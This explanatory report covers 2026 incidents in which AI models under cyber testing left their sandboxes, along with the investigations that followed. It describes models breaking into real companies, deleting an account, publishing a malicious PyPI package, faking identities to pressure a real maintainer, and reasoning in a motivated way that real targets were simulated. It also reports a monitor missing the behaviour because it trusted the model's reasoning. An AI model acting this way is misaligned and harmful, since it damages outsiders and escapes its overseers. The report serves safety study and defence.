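On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents it found. In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records of tests and training and found nothing else as serious.

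In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the ranges, which came from an outside company called Irregular, were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The incidents covered seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

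In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user at a fictional company. It failed to find the name on the intended machine, searched more widely and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It broke in, collected passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run it also deleted a user's account. The model recognised that the company was real but carried on, assuming it was part of the exercise.

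Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that check new software for malware. One of the systems leaked its login details to the model, which used them to enter that company's live database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

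An internal research model lost its target when the range automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then broke into an unrelated company's machine. Much later it recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked out its own target and tried to end the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

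By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents more on the faulty set-up of the tests than on the models' alignment. It had told the models that there was no internet, so they arguably had reason to think that what they found was a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it had identified by then, was the only one to stop.

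Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) added that the models had reasoned in a motivated way and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In its full assessment on 9 September, Anthropic called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

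Part of the evidence came from a test in which fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw, one at a time, the replies it had received from computers during the incident. The copies judged 79 per cent of the replies likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only three replies, or about 1 per cent, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

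This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the copies hadn't spent hours in an exercise that Anthropic had described as a simulation. A reasonable person who had been told the same thing might also dismiss one odd sign, but each further sign should make them less confident that it was a simulation. Suppose the model starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent signs, the odds are 128 to 99 in favour of the real internet. After ten, the probability that it is real is about 91 per cent. The signs in a good replica would not be independent, because its builders would fake many of them together. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

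### Re-running the models with different evidence

Anthropic tested whether the model's stated belief affected its behaviour by editing what the model had just read at chosen points in the record, then re-running it from there. When a re-run lasted several steps, another Claude model wrote the computers' replies, so the re-run could not harm anyone.

Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificates, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of re-runs, whether the added signs suggested the internet was real or fake. If the model had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, signs that it was real should have made it attack less often.

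An explicit line saying that the computer was live on the public internet and not a replica worked better. When Anthropic added it, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, but in 22 per cent of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

Anthropic tried reminding Mythos 5 that it could touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more steps since reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model carries on mostly because it has already started.

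Mythos 5's answers to questions also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to its plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. By the time it published the package, almost none did. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. This suggests that the model's answers depended partly on who it was told would read them.

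Anthropic also translated Mythos 5's activations into words, as it had with Mythos Preview. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the translation suggested that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

Anthropic's cautious optimism in July had rested partly on one run in which the research model decided to stop, and re-runs showed that this run was lucky. Starting from the point where it had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of re-runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would have about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred (1 − 0.945¹⁰). Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

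Opus 4.7 responded instead to evidence that it didn't have permission. It had already accepted that the company was real, so adding a record showing that the target was a long-established business barely changed how often it touched the company's systems (69 per cent of re-runs before, 67 per cent after). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those re-runs it only read material without changing anything. A direct note from the operator cut the figure to zero.

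These experiments support Anthropic's later explanation for Mythos 5, but the faulty connection still mattered, because none of the four incidents would have happened on a sealed range. Most of the re-runs began partway through a record in which the model had already left its task, so they can't show how often a model starting from the beginning would leave it.

### A test with the internet switched on

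In UK AISI's incident, the models had internet access by design rather than through a faulty connection. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI gave them access partly so that they could download tools, and it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models. It ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

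Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The model also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

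The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being vigilant. In some runs, Mythos 5 had treated the challenge as unsolvable within the rules because of a mistake in the instructions. But it also went beyond the test in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

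Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack to see what would have stopped it. On long tasks, a model's working memory fills up, so the system replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet was real. A simulator with no internet access then responded to the model's next actions.

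Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding an instruction headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better than giving the model facts from which it could have drawn the same conclusion, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

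This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement about the real internet stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. The placement of the statements may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the computer reply that the model read just before acting, whereas the institute put its statements in a long summary that also described a plan already under way. This explanation would fit the momentum Anthropic found, but neither group tested it directly.

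Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why models said they thought the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 made these arguments more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones.

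Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked while admitting the harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which more often wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment.

### Replications inside a simulator

Both organisations then built simulated exercises to see how often models would behave this way. Anthropic placed models in a realistic simulated internet and gave them challenges that they could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. It counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at a challenge had failed, and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

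| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 came out worst in both, but the two groups' figures for the newer models are very different. This is partly because only Anthropic counted models that faked an identity and then gave up. Anthropic also warns that its figures depend on the details of its automated auditor, the model that simulates the rest of the world and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often one will attack somebody.

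Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions in 9 of UK AISI's 43 runs on the real internet (21 per cent), far below either figure in the table. The simulated exercises probably encouraged such actions more, because Anthropic's had no permitted solution and UK AISI's began after a series of failures. Anthropic doesn't know how often real users set tasks like these.

A deeper reason to doubt these replications is that the people and computers in Anthropic's exercise really were simulated. In every run where a model took a severely harmful action, it treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs, and in the other 24 per cent it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. Such claims were false in the July incidents, but in the exercise a model that noticed clumsy dialogue written by another language model could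 correctly conclude that nobody would be hurt.

A simulated exercise therefore can't directly show how often a model will mistake the real world for a simulation. Researchers can still check whether the model's argument follows from its evidence, as they did with the coding-assistant file. They can also ask whether the model should act destructively at all when it might be wrong about being in a simulation. Anthropic considers it a problem if a model thinks aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, because the model may not be able to tell reliably when it is in one.

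The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do something severe. But they more often suspected that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2 per cent of the institute's scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher rates in the newer Claude models, and could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

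OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder still to assess. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of the institute's scenarios, but it correctly wrote in 89 per cent of the scenarios that the results from its tools were fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but if the model was treating those results as fabricated, the attacks are weak evidence of what it would do to a real person.

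### Habits from simulated training

Anthropic suspects that training in simulations contributed to the mistake. Models practise on many mock websites and applications, so they may learn to assume that an uncertain situation is simulated. In one training task, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket and had access to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without permission could be financial misuse, but used it anyway because it was in a sandbox.

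Episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour in this way made up about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training and became less common as training went on. Anthropic found no single cause for the July behaviour. The habit may still have carried over from training to the real internet, where the same excuse was false.

Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't finish them. Employees found a version trained without these tasks more usable, and the company released that one. It now calls omitting them a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy trained on more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic measured this in simulated scenarios too, so the same doubt applies.

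### Realism against isolation

Testers want a range to resemble the real world so that the results transfer and models don't behave differently because they recognise a test. But if the range has an open connection, making it more realistic also makes it easier for a model to mistake real targets for simulated ones. Anthropic points out that a realistic-looking company is not, by itself, clear evidence that it is outside the exercise.

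Sealing the range prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because a model that can't reach the internet can't download a tool that any human attacker would use. Testers can put copies of public services inside the range, but the copies will have gaps, and models look for them. The research model took a missing file store and some suspiciously fast replies as signs that its internet was fake, although the internet it was using was real.

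The incidents also involved different failures of isolation. Anthropic and Irregular left a connection open by mistake, UK AISI opened one on purpose, and OpenAI's models found a flaw in a sandbox that was meant to be closed. Correcting a setting would not have stopped the OpenAI models, so testers also have to look for flaws in the sandbox. Jungco reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that the OpenAI agent behind the Hugging Face breach reached four other public services during the same test. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

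UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The institute now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is building controls that would allow only selected connections, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test.

Anthropic paused its tests while it tightened them. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to running hacking exercises without internet access by default, and to checking before each exercise that the model has no access. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted area. Before starting, testers should have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under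 close supervision and without internet access. They should tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

Some of the changes are to the exercise itself. Testers must tell the model which systems it may touch, and give it instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, which would make the description false. Instructions also usually worked better than statements of fact in the replays.

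Testers must also confirm that the challenge has a solution. In most of Anthropic's incidents, the model began searching elsewhere after its target had failed or it had no approaches left to try. In one set of re-runs, which started from the point where the target had disappeared, Anthropic gave the research model a working way to abandon a broken task without penalty. The model used it within four steps every time. Providing this option takes little effort, but it works only if the model detects that the task is broken.

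A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it checks. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, which reviews records after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but it built them after it knew what to look for.

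Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to records and staff for at least eight weeks to investigate all four incidents. UK AISI is also sharing its records with METR. METR had published no findings from either investigation by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's wider claims about risk, but it relies only on the company's August report and does not investigate the incidents.
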